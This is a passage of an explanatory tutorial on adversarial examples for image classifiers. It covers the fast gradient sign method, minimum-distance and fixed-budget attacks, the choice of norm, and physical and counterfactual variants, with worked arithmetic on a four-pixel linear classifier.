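# The fast gradient sign method and other ways of generating adversarial examples, with and without gradients

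## Classifiers, input gradients and levels of access

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The input is usually a photograph, and a person sees little or no difference between the original and the altered version. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists attacks of the same kind on speech recognition, text, video and malware detection.

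Methods for making adversarial examples are called attacks. Many of them use the model's gradients, which measure how fast the model's error changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, is the simplest and best known of these. Other attacks use only the model's answers. To understand either kind, it helps to know roughly how a classifier turns pixels into a label.

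### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values, usually scaled between 0 and 1, and returns one label from a fixed set. It first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

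A picture of four pixels is enough to do all this by hand. Let the classes be A and B, and let the classifier compute a single number,

z = w·x + b, with w = (4, −2, 1, −1) and b = −0.2,

answering A if z is positive and B otherwise. (With two classes one logit will do, since only the difference between the two scores affects the result. Softmax then reduces to 1/(1 + e^−z) for class A.) For the uniformly grey picture x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), z = 2 − 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the probability of class A is 0.69. Suppose that A is the correct label.

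A real network has many nonlinear layers between the pixels and the logits. The four-pixel classifier has none, so it is a poor model of a real network where curvature matters, but it does show what a gradient is.

### The loss and its two gradients

The loss is a number that is large when the model's prediction is far from the correct label. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For the grey picture, this is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. The loss would be 0.01 if the model had given class A a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if it had given class A a probability of 0.01.

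Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss over a large set of labelled pictures. The training software uses backpropagation to calculate how the loss responds to each weight. It runs a picture forward through the network, then works backwards from the loss one layer at a time, using the chain rule to multiply the rates of change together. One further step of the same calculation gives the rate at which the loss responds to each pixel. The input gradient is the list of these rates for all the input values, with the model held fixed. Ordinary training doesn't use this step, because the pictures are fixed data and only the weights change. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels.

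In the four-pixel classifier both gradients fit on a line. The loss changes with z at a rate of 0.69 − 1 = −0.31. Since z is a sum of weights times pixels, it changes with each weight at a rate equal to the pixel, and with each pixel at a rate equal to the weight:

- gradient with respect to the weights: −0.31 · x = (−0.155, −0.155, −0.155, −0.155)
- gradient with respect to the input: −0.31 · w = (−1.24, 0.62, −0.31, 0.31)

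Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 therefore lowers the loss by about 0.012, and brightening the second by the same amount raises it by about 0.006. To make the classifier fail, an attacker would darken the first and third pixels and brighten the other two. Attacks differ in how much they change each pixel.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, work out the same quantity for several kinds of model. They differentiate the classifier's score instead of its loss, and for a linear classifier the answer is simply the weight vector w, the same at every input. For a network with one layer of hidden units and a sigmoid output, the chain rule gives

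∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

where g is the output, δₖ is the output of hidden unit k, vₖᵢ is the weight from input i to that unit, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the output. This gradient depends on the input. It also shrinks towards zero when g comes close to 0 or 1, so a very confident network can have a score that is almost flat around a given picture. An attacker who follows the gradient then has little to follow.

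### What counts as an adversarial example

The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. A misclassification is an output that differs from a reference label. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, uses the true label of the original picture and assumes that the perturbation doesn't change it. Large perturbations can break this assumption. If someone redraws a handwritten 3 until it is a 7, a model that classifies it as a 7 is correct. Limits on the size of the perturbation are a proxy for the condition that people would still give the picture its original label.

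A limit on total change can be a rough stand-in for the requirement that an image keep its true label. In one demonstration, Biggio and colleagues altered a 3 so that a linear classifier would take it for a 7. When they followed the gradient alone, the altered digit looked only slightly like a 7, and the classifier reliably got it wrong. When they added a term that pulled the image towards known examples of 7, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. Both versions stayed within the same limit, but it is debatable whether the mixture's true label is still 3.

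An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. An untargeted attacker raises the loss for the correct label, and a targeted attacker lowers the loss for the chosen one. The two attacks are equivalent when there are only two classes, as in the four-pixel classifier. With a thousand classes, a targeted attack can be much harder, because it may be easy to make the model mistake a dog for a similar breed but much harder to make it answer "ostrich".

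Older work in computer security uses "targeted" differently. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) use it only for attacks on particular samples or users, rather than on anyone. They call an attack "error-specific" if it aims for a particular wrong class and "error-generic" if any wrong class will do.

### What the attacker can see

How much of the model an attacker can inspect varies a great deal. For the grey four-pixel picture the main levels come to this:

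| Access | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | w, b, z = 0.8 and the input gradient (−1.24, 0.62, −0.31, 0.31) |
| Scores | 0.69 for A, 0.31 for B |
| Label only | A |
| No queries | nothing from the target model |

Scores give an attacker much more information than labels do. If the attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.01 and sends the picture in again, the score for A rises from 0.690 to 0.698, which reveals something about the first weight. An attacker who sees only the label learns almost nothing, because it is A both times.

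Suya and colleagues give realistic cases for each of the restricted levels. A face-recognition service may report only "match" or "no match". A malware writer may be unable to query the detector on the victim's machine before the actual attack. At the least restricted of these levels, an attacker may have the model running on their own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, which allows unlimited queries and full scores but hides the weights. Many commercial services fall between scores and labels, returning scores for just the few most likely classes. Suya and colleagues consider this the most likely situation for attacks on deployed services, and found only one earlier attack designed for it.

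An attack is called white-box if the attacker has access to the model's weights, and black-box if the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals. Grey-box attacks are in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Few real attackers have white-box access, but NIST still studies white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst case.

A black-box attacker still knows something about the classifier. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels. Outside images, this background knowledge can decide whether an attack works. Some malware detectors run a program and watch its behaviour, so padding the file with code that never executes is useless against them. An attacker has to know at least that much about the features before they can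 learn anything from queries.

### Knowledge of the model and needs of the algorithm

The terms white-box and black-box describe the attacker. Attack algorithms also differ in whether they take gradients or only a model's outputs as input. Algorithms that need only outputs work on any kind of model, and the textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* calls them model-agnostic.

People often conflate an attack's method with the attacker's knowledge of the model. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) note in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that gradient-based attacks are often called "white-box", but they prefer to name the information each attack uses. The shortcut is understandable, because computing the target's own gradients requires its weights. Suya and colleagues separate the two, describing the grouping of attacks by method as "orthogonal" to grouping them by the attacker's knowledge.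 Three awkward cases suggest that this separation is right.

An attacker who cannot see inside the target can train a substitute model, compute adversarial examples from the substitute's gradients and send them to the target. This is a black-box attack on the target, even though every step of the algorithm uses gradients. *BlackboxBench* (2023), which collects black-box attacks for comparison, therefore includes the iterative form of the fast gradient sign method. The same code is a white-box attack when the attacker runs it on the target itself. The survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) likewise records gradient-based attacks on PDF malware detectors by attackers with full knowledge and by attackers with partial knowledge.

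An attacker can know everything about a decision tree and still have no useful gradient. Suppose the four-pixel classifier is replaced with a tree that answers A only if the first pixel is brighter than 0.4. The output is constant on either side of the threshold, so the input gradient is zero everywhere except at 0.4, where it does not exist. An attacker who can read the tree sees that darkening the first pixel from 0.5 to 0.39 changes the label. For larger trees and forests, Biggio and Roli mention specialised search strategies, or else an attack that uses the gradients of a differentiable substitute.

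Some attacks need only the target's outputs but still follow a gradient, which they estimate by nudging the input and recording how the scores change. Other attacks use the scores for random or evolutionary search and never estimate a gradient. Suya and colleagues list many of these, so Brendel and colleagues' earlier description of score-based attacks in general as estimating the gradient "on a conceptual level" is too broad. Against the one-question tree, small nudges never change the scores, so the estimated gradient is always zero and useless, whereas a search that tries larger changes can cross the threshold by chance.

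"Gradient-based" can mean that an attack requires access to the target's gradients or only that it follows some gradient. An attack can follow a gradient without having access to the target's. It is hard to assess a claim that gradients are necessary, or that hiding them is a defence, without knowing which meaning is intended.

### Early history

The first targets were spam filters. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter; NIST traces it to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. Spammers did best by first changing the words the filter weighted most heavily. For some years many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be more robust, and in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked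 for only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and colleagues suspected that this attack was suited to linear models, so they followed the gradient of the nonlinear model instead. Their detectors counted keywords in a PDF, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could nearly always defeat a linear detector with 5 to 10 additions, and nonlinear detectors were vulnerable as well. Attacks computed on a substitute model trained on 100 files worked almost as well as those computed on the real one. The attack was less effective against neural networks at first, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to flat regions where the gradient is close to zero. Adding a term to the attack's objective that drew the files towards known harmless ones helped it get past these regions.

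Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while studying what deep networks learn. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see visible changes to the object or its background. The changes were almost invisible, and Szegedy and colleagues found one for every picture they tried on every network they studied. They also coined the term "adversarial examples". Random noise is much less effective than these perturbations. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hardly readable, still left 51% of them correctly classified. Plain linear classifiers in the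 same experiments were vulnerable too, failing completely at average distortions between 0.06 and 0.14.

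## Attack as a search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples by solving an optimisation problem. Take a picture x with m pixel values, a classifier f and a wrong label l that the attacker wants. The task is to find the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The symbol ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The first condition requires the classifier to give the attacker's label, l. The second keeps every pixel between black and white, so the result is still a valid image. This is a minimum-distance attack because it looks for the image nearest to x that the classifier labels l.

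### The exact answer for a linear classifier

The four-pixel classifier is simple enough that the smallest change can be calculated exactly. It outputs A for the grey picture because z = 0.8, and it switches to B when z falls to 0. A perturbation r changes z by w·r, so the attacker needs the smallest r for which w·r = −0.8.

Which r is smallest depends on the norm used to measure its size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three norms commonly used in attacks on images. L0 counts the changed values, L2 is the Euclidean length above, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

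The L∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so changing all four pixels by 0.1 counts the same as changing one by 0.1. The attacker therefore changes them all, each in the direction that lowers z. If every pixel moves by ε, z falls by (4 + 2 + 1 + 1)ε = 8ε, so the distance to the boundary is 0.8/8 = 0.1. The L2 norm penalizes large changes to single pixels more heavily, and the smallest perturbation changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. The distance is then 0.8/√22 ≈ 0.171. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels and ignores how much each one changes. Darkening the first pixel by 0.2 lowers z by 0.8, so changing one pixel is enough.

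| Norm to minimise | Best perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| L2 | (−0.145, +0.073, −0.036, +0.036) | 4 | 0.171 | 0.145 |
| L0 | (−0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each perturbation is the smallest only when measured by its own norm. The first changes every pixel a little and the last changes a single pixel a lot, yet both have the same Euclidean length.

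The same reasoning works for any linear classifier with a score z = w·x + b. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, the distance from x to the boundary is

- in L∞: |z| / Σ|wᵢ|
- in L2: |z| / √(Σwᵢ²)
- in L1, which adds up the absolute changes: |z| / max|wᵢ|

These formulas follow from Hölder's inequality, which says that |w·r| is at most the norm of r times a matching norm of w (the "dual" norm). In L1 the best attack changes only the pixel with the largest weight, which for the grey picture gives the same answer as L0. L0 isn't a true norm and has no such formula, so the attacker works out how far each pixel could lower z by itself, then changes the pixels that lower it most until the total reaches |z|. Because pixel values are limited, changing the third pixel alone would not be enough, since it would have to fall from 0.5 to −0.3.

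The rule also separates distance from confidence. Halving all the weights and b lowers the probability of class A for the grey picture from 0.69 to 0.60, but z and the weights shrink by the same factor and the boundary stays where it was.

The choice of norm determines what an attack looks like on a photograph. An L∞ attack usually leaves a faint, even speckle over the whole picture. An L2 attack changes some areas more than others, depending on where the model is sensitive. An L0 attack leaves most of the picture untouched but may turn a few pixels into glaring dots. The one-pixel attack, discussed with the score-based attacks, changes only a single pixel. L0 attacks on colour pictures also differ in how they count changes. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its three colour values change, whereas an earlier L0 attack counted each colour value separately.

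### The penalty form for deep networks

A deep network has no such formula. The condition f(x + r) = l is the difficult part, because a label gives an optimiser very little to work with. It stays the same over whole regions and then changes abruptly at the decision boundary. The region in which the network answers l can also have a complicated shape, so a search may settle on one part of the boundary and miss a nearer part elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved an easier problem that approximates the first:

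minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss here is for the attacker's label l, so reducing it moves the network's output towards l. This loss changes gradually with the pixels and has a gradient. The constant c sets how heavily the search penalizes the size of the perturbation.

For each value of c, the attacker runs L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method that uses its last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, and so takes better-aimed steps than plain gradient descent. The "box-constrained" version keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. When the method settles, the attacker checks whether the network outputs l, adjusts c and runs it again. Carlini and Wagner suggest choosing c by bisection, which halves the range of possible values each time. The procedure is slow because every step of every run needs a new gradient.

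It is easy to adjust c in the wrong direction. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum c at which the network answers l, but in their formula c multiplies the size of the perturbation. A very small c makes perturbations almost free, so the optimiser reduces the loss as far as it can and ends up a long way from the original picture. A very large c makes any change too expensive, and the picture stays as it is. The closest adversarial example comes from the *largest* c that still succeeds. For the grey four-pixel picture, with L2 as the measure of size and B as the attacker's label, the solutions are:

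| c | L2 size of the best perturbation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | A |
| 3 | 0.048 | A |
| 2.345 | 0.171 | B, exactly on the boundary |
| 2 | 0.234 | B |
| 1 | 0.449 | B |

This pattern holds for any network, provided that the optimiser finds the true minimum each time. Let r₁ be the best perturbation at a price c₁ and r₂ the best at a higher price c₂, with losses L₁ and L₂. Since each is the best at its own price,

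c₁|r₁| + L₁ ≤ c₁|r₂| + L₂ and c₂|r₂| + L₂ ≤ c₂|r₁| + L₁

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the losses leaves (c₂ − c₁)|r₂| ≤ (c₂ − c₁)|r₁|, so r₂ is no larger than r₁.

"Minimum c" is probably a slip, since it would be correct if c multiplied the loss. Dividing the formula by c gives that form, with 1/c in front of the loss. In their own attack, which takes many gradient steps, Carlini and Wagner multiply the term that measures success by c and look for the smallest value that works. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but changed the digits more than necessary.

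According to Szegedy and colleagues, the penalty method gives the exact minimum if the loss is convex, meaning it is bowl-shaped and has no separate dips where an optimiser can get stuck. The four-pixel classifier has a convex loss, but deep networks generally do not, so for them the method gives only an approximation.

### Distances on handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues applied the method to six classifiers of handwritten digits, using 784-pixel pictures. Three were linear and differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two were networks with two hidden layers, and the last was built on an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its input. The researchers measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel, which is the L2 length of the change divided by √784 = 28. For comparison, they added random Gaussian noise to the same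 training pictures.

| Classifier | Error, clean | Error, noise of 0.1 | Error, noise of 0.3 | Average distortion for 100% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 6.7% | 5.0% | 15.6% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 10% | 10.1% | 11.3% | 0.10 |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 21.2% | 18.3% | 22.7% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0% | 4.3% | 0.065 |
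| Autoencoder features | 0.57% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 0.086 |

The distortion of 0.058 that defeated the smaller hidden-layer network has an L2 length of about 1.6, less than that of turning three pixels from black to white. Random noise about five times as large made the same network misclassify one picture in twenty. In a separate test on pictures outside the training set, noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations, 0.06, raised the error of three small networks only slightly, from 2.0–2.1% to 2.2–2.6%.

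Strong weight decay more than doubled the distance for the linear classifiers, but it also produced a model that misclassified a fifth of the clean digits. The distances were even smaller on photographs, averaging 0.0065 per pixel value over 64 examples for AlexNet, an early deep network. That is less than two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

All these figures are upper bounds on the true minimum distances. If an attack finds a perturbation of a certain length, the nearest error is no further away than that, but it may be closer. Carlini and Wagner note that a later L2 attack, DeepFool, found closer adversarial examples than the L-BFGS method did. A lower bound requires a proof that no error exists within some distance, which they describe as much harder in practice.

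### From the smallest change to a fixed budget

Other attackers decide on the size of the perturbation first. They choose a budget ε and do as much damage as they can within it:

maximise loss(x + r, y) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here y is the correct label. The fast gradient sign method quickly approximates the solution under L∞ with one signed gradient step.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε = 0.05 can lower z for the grey four-pixel picture from 0.8 to 0.4. This raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.51, but the classifier still answers A. At ε = 0.1, z reaches 0 and the answer becomes B. A minimum-distance attacker would stop there. At ε = 0.2, the loss is 1.17 and the classifier is more confident in the wrong answer.

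The two problems contain the same information about where the errors are. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier answer anything other than y. A perfect attack with budget ε succeeds if ε is at least d(x), because that perturbation fits the budget, and fails if ε is smaller, because every perturbation that causes an error is then too large. The smallest ε at which the attack succeeds is therefore d(x).

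Papers on attacks often plot success rate against ε. For a perfect attack, the success rate at each ε is the share of pictures whose minimum distance is ε or less, so the curve is the cumulative distribution of the minimum distances. Suppose there are four pictures of class A in which the last three pixels are 0.5 and the first is 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Their scores are 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4, and dividing by 8 gives minimum L∞ distances of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A perfect attack succeeds on one picture at ε = 0.05, two at 0.1, three at 0.2 and all four at 0.3. Pictures that the model already gets wrong have a distance of 0, so if they are included, the curve starts at the model's ordinary error rate.

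A result at a single ε is one point on this curve, while an average distance summarizes the whole curve, so the two can rank models differently. Suppose one model has distances of 0.1 and 0.1 on two pictures, and another has 0.02 and 0.4. The second model has the larger average distance, but at ε = 0.05 an attack can succeed on its first picture, while no attack can succeed against the first model.

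When a real attack misses some errors, its success curve lies below the true one and the model looks more robust than it is. A minimum-distance attack that overestimates the distances has the same effect.

The loss is also only a proxy for error. With two classes, the perturbation that raises the loss most also does most to change the answer, but with three it may not. Suppose the first class is correct and the attacker can reach probabilities of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) or (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) within the budget. The first option has the higher loss, but only the second makes the model wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by defining robust error directly, as the share of inputs for which some perturbation within ε produces a wrong label. The success curve plots this share, but it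 has no useful gradient.

### Norms and what people see

Both problems assume that a perturbation with a small norm makes little difference to a person. Carlini and Wagner treat the norms as reasonable approximations of perceived similarity but concede that none is perfect. Cases where the approximation fails are easy to find. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple and, separately, added random noise to the original photograph. Both altered pictures are at an L2 distance of 19 from the original.

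Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect distance, in which any two pictures of the same thing are closer than two pictures of different things, is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. Given such a distance and a labelled example of each class, one could correctly label any new picture by finding the closest example.

Another approach is to replace pixel norms with human judgement. Unrestricted attacks recolour a picture or alter it with an image generator, and their inventors often claim that nobody will notice. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) turn this claim into a testable definition. People must give the altered picture the same label as the original, and the model must give it a different one. In place of a norm, the definition requires people's average rating of how real the altered pictures look to be within a tolerance Δ of their average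 rating for unaltered ones.

They then tested six such attacks on 346 participants, each of whom rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). With a tolerance of 0.2, none of the attacks was imperceptible. AdvPP, which uses an image generator, came closest, with average ratings of −0.52 for altered pictures and 0.59 for real ones. Natural Color Fool, which recolours parts of the picture, did worst, at −1.69 and 1.03. It fooled the model on 92% of the pictures, compared with only 8% for AdvPP.

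The gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of tolerance, but there are two reasons to interpret them cautiously. The target was a network trained to resist small L∞ perturbations, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest that this may have forced the attacks to make more obvious changes than they would need against an ordinary network. Participants also rated pictures one at a time, so the study measured whether a picture looks edited, not whether someone could tell it apart from the original.

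Automatic measures of image quality were a poor substitute for the participants' judgements. Taken together, the main measures that Fazlija and colleagues tried ranked Natural Color Fool best, although people noticed it most. In a separate comparison of 15 measures that score each altered picture against its original, even the best rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the human ratings. They estimate that a study with people costs about £215 per attack, which is affordable as a final check. But an optimiser that takes thousands of steps can't include a study at each one, so for now it needs a formula, and the pixel norms are at least simple.

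### Small changes that alter the true label

A norm can also be too permissive. Tramèr and colleagues reversed the usual attack by looking for perturbations that change what people see while the model's prediction stays the same. For each of 100 handwritten digits, an algorithm found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and built a perturbation from the difference. They also made some perturbations by hand. An attempt succeeded if at least 70% of human labellers agreed on a new label.

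With an L∞ budget of 0.3, 21% of the automatic attempts succeeded. With a budget of 0.4 it was 37%, and 88% of those made by hand. In L0, changing 20 pixels was enough to turn one 3 into a 5. (At an L∞ budget of 0.5 the whole task would be hopeless, because every picture is within 0.5 of uniform grey.)

This is a problem for models that resist perturbations too well. One model came with a proof that it would classify 87% of the test digits correctly under any L∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the digits altered within that limit, it agreed with the human labellers in 60% of the automatic cases and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same, and in these cases the correct answer had changed.

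Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single budget can avoid the problem. Let ε* be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true label of a given picture. If a model resists every perturbation up to a budget above ε*, it will misclassify that changed picture. With a budget below ε*, it may still be fooled by larger perturbations that people consider harmless, such as a slight shift of the whole digit. Only a distance measure that matched human labelling would remove the conflict, and they showed that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

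The budget affects how much this conflict matters. Tramèr and colleagues chose handwritten digits because, in 2020, these were the only vision task on which models could resist large perturbations. The network in Fazlija and colleagues' study was trained on photographs for an L∞ budget of 4/255, about one twenty-fifth of 0.4. A change that small seems unlikely to turn one object into another. But on digits, even models that resisted only perturbations below 0.1 were more vulnerable to the reverse attack than ordinary models, so the conflict can also arise at less extreme budgets.

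### Attackers who need not be subtle

The smallest-change problem also assumes that the attacker cares whether the perturbation is small. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found little reason for many attackers to care. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers know that the stream is illegal and don't mind odd borders, so long as they can follow the fight. In practice, pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and these changes are very large in any norm.

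Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers by which inputs they can submit. The most constrained attacker is given a particular input and must change it undetectably. Someone distributing pirated material has more freedom, since only the content has to survive. Someone who plays a hidden command to a voice assistant may use any recording that doesn't arouse suspicion, and a malware writer may use any file that still does its job. The least constrained attacker can submit anything. Several of these cases have no original from which to measure a distance.

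They conclude that the papers on defences against small perturbations mostly studied toy problems with no connection to a specific security threat. They make an exception for some older work, such as research on spam that limited the number of changes and gave a realistic reason for doing so. A norm makes sense as a limit when it measures a real burden on the attacker, as L0 did in the attacks on PDF detectors by Biggio and colleagues, where the number of added keywords measured the work involved.

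Physical attacks change the constraint to suit the situation. The textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* describes a printable sticker by Brown and colleagues that makes a classifier mistake a banana for a toaster. They limited where the picture could change rather than how much, allowing anything inside one patch. They optimised the sticker over many backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work wherever someone put it.

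A one-pixel sticker shows why this is so effective against the four-pixel classifier. If the sticker makes the first pixel black, z becomes −2x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 0.2, which is positive only if the third pixel is much brighter than the second and fourth. Only about 4% of all possible pictures with a black first pixel meet this condition, so the attacker doesn't need to see the rest of the picture or compute a new perturbation for it.

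Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier classified as a rifle from almost every angle. A minimum-distance example is badly suited to changes in viewing conditions because it lies at the decision boundary. The L∞ solution for the grey picture is (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6), where z = 0. If the lighting makes every pixel 20% brighter, z rises to 0.04 and the classifier classifies the picture as A again. A budget of 0.105 instead of 0.1 would have kept the example adversarial, but the attacker has to plan for the change in lighting.

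Their method, expectation over transformation, does this by including the changes in the optimisation. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations and changes of scale, and a target class yₜ, then looks for the altered input x′ that solves

maximise E[log P(yₜ | t(x′))] subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

where E is the average over transformations drawn from T and d is a distance. The first expression rewards an object that the model takes for the target in many different views. The second keeps the object close to the original on average, as it appears in those views. This is still a fixed-budget attack, but the budget now applies to what the camera sees.

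### The same search as an explanation

The smallest change that alters a decision can be useful to the person the decision affects. A bank that turns down a loan might tell the applicant that a slightly higher salary would have been enough. Statements of this kind are counterfactual explanations, and Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose to find them by solving

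minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the outcome that the applicant wanted and x′ is the altered application. They increase λ until the prediction is close enough to y′. Since λ multiplies the prediction term, the search runs in the opposite direction from the one over Szegedy and colleagues' c, but it is otherwise nearly the same procedure. Wachter and colleagues describe an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name".

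They measure distance with L1 instead, and divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature usually varies. Minimizing L1 distance tends to change only a few features, which makes for an explanation that people can follow. For the grey four-pixel picture, the L1 solution without the scaling gives a good explanation, which is that the answer would have been B if the first pixel had been 0.3 instead of 0.5. An explanation based on the L∞ solution would have to include all four pixels.

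The formula doesn't determine whether such an x′ is an adversarial example. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2021) imagines a classifier that is always right. It has counterfactuals, because one can still ask what the smallest change from a 3 to a 9 would be, but it has no adversarial examples. He concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A counterfactual must also be as close as possible to the original, or it may include changes irrelevant to the decision, but an attacker can accept a perturbation somewhat larger than necessary.

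Freiesleben also explains why the same search tends to produce errors on images and sensible explanations on tabular data. The space of possible images is vast compared with the training set, so the nearest input with another label is probably unlike anything the model has learned from. A loan application has few features, they depend on each other in simpler ways, and researchers often add conditions that keep the altered application realistic. This account is plausible, but the tendency has exceptions. In one of his own examples, a loan applicant discovers that the model treats pets as a sign of reliability and gets approved by claiming to have two more.

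### The case for small norms

Defenders of norm bounds can accept most of these objections. Tramèr and colleagues, who are among the critics, explain that the broad definition of an adversarial example, any input on which the model disagrees with the true label, is hard to work with because someone must supply the true label every time. A norm bound lets researchers make progress without this step. Anyone with the model can check whether a perturbation is within ε, and researchers can prove theorems about all the perturbations that are.

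Robustness within a small budget is also a minimum requirement. If changing each pixel by 1/255 makes a model mistake a dog for an ostrich, an attacker with a larger budget can use the same change. Failing this test is therefore a concern for almost any digital application. It is weaker evidence about physical attacks, since someone with a printer can't control individual pixels so precisely.

Passing the test proves much less. Natural Color Fool defeated the network on 92% of the pictures, although that network had been chosen for its resistance to small L∞ perturbations. The experiments on digits also show that a higher budget doesn't always produce a better model, so the requirement should stay well below the point where labels begin to change.

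The objections matter less for comparing attack algorithms. Two attacks with the same model, pictures, norm and ε address the same problem, and the one that finds more errors is better at solving it, even if the norm is a poor guide to what people see.

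## The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow L-BFGS search with a fixed-budget attack that needs only one gradient, so that they could afford to generate new adversarial examples continually while a network trained. The altered picture is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the loss, y is the correct label and ∇ₓJ is the input gradient. The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient therefore gets brighter or darker by the same amount ε, whichever raises the loss.

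### Deriving the step

The attacker wants to maximise J(x + r, y) without changing any pixel by more than ε. In a deep network this is hard, because the effect of changing one pixel depends on what happens to the others. Goodfellow and colleagues avoid the difficulty by replacing the loss near x with its first-order approximation, which treats it as a straight slope:

J(x + r, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₘrₘ

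where rᵢ is the change to pixel i and gᵢ is that pixel's entry in the input gradient. The attacker can't influence J(x, y), so only the sum matters, and each pixel contributes its own term to it.

An L∞ budget also limits each pixel separately. It requires every rᵢ to lie between −ε and ε, however much the other pixels change, so the attacker can choose each change independently. The best choice is +ε if gᵢ is positive and −ε if it is negative. If gᵢ is zero, changing the pixel does not affect the approximate loss, so it can be left unchanged. Together these choices give the formula above, and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₘ|).

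The size of gᵢ determines how much the attacker gains from changing a pixel, but it doesn't affect the best change. The attacker changes a pixel with a gradient of 0.001 by as much as one with a gradient of 5, because under this budget changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

The argument works for any loss that has a gradient. In lecture slides, Chan (2020) replaces cross-entropy with a loss that compares the score of the attacker's chosen class with the highest other score, and linearises that loss.

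### The step on four pixels

For the grey picture, the input gradient is (−1.24, 0.62, −0.31, 0.31), so its signs are (−1, +1, −1, +1). With ε = 0.15 the altered picture is (0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.65), and

z = 4(0.35) − 2(0.65) + 0.35 − 0.65 − 0.2 = −0.4

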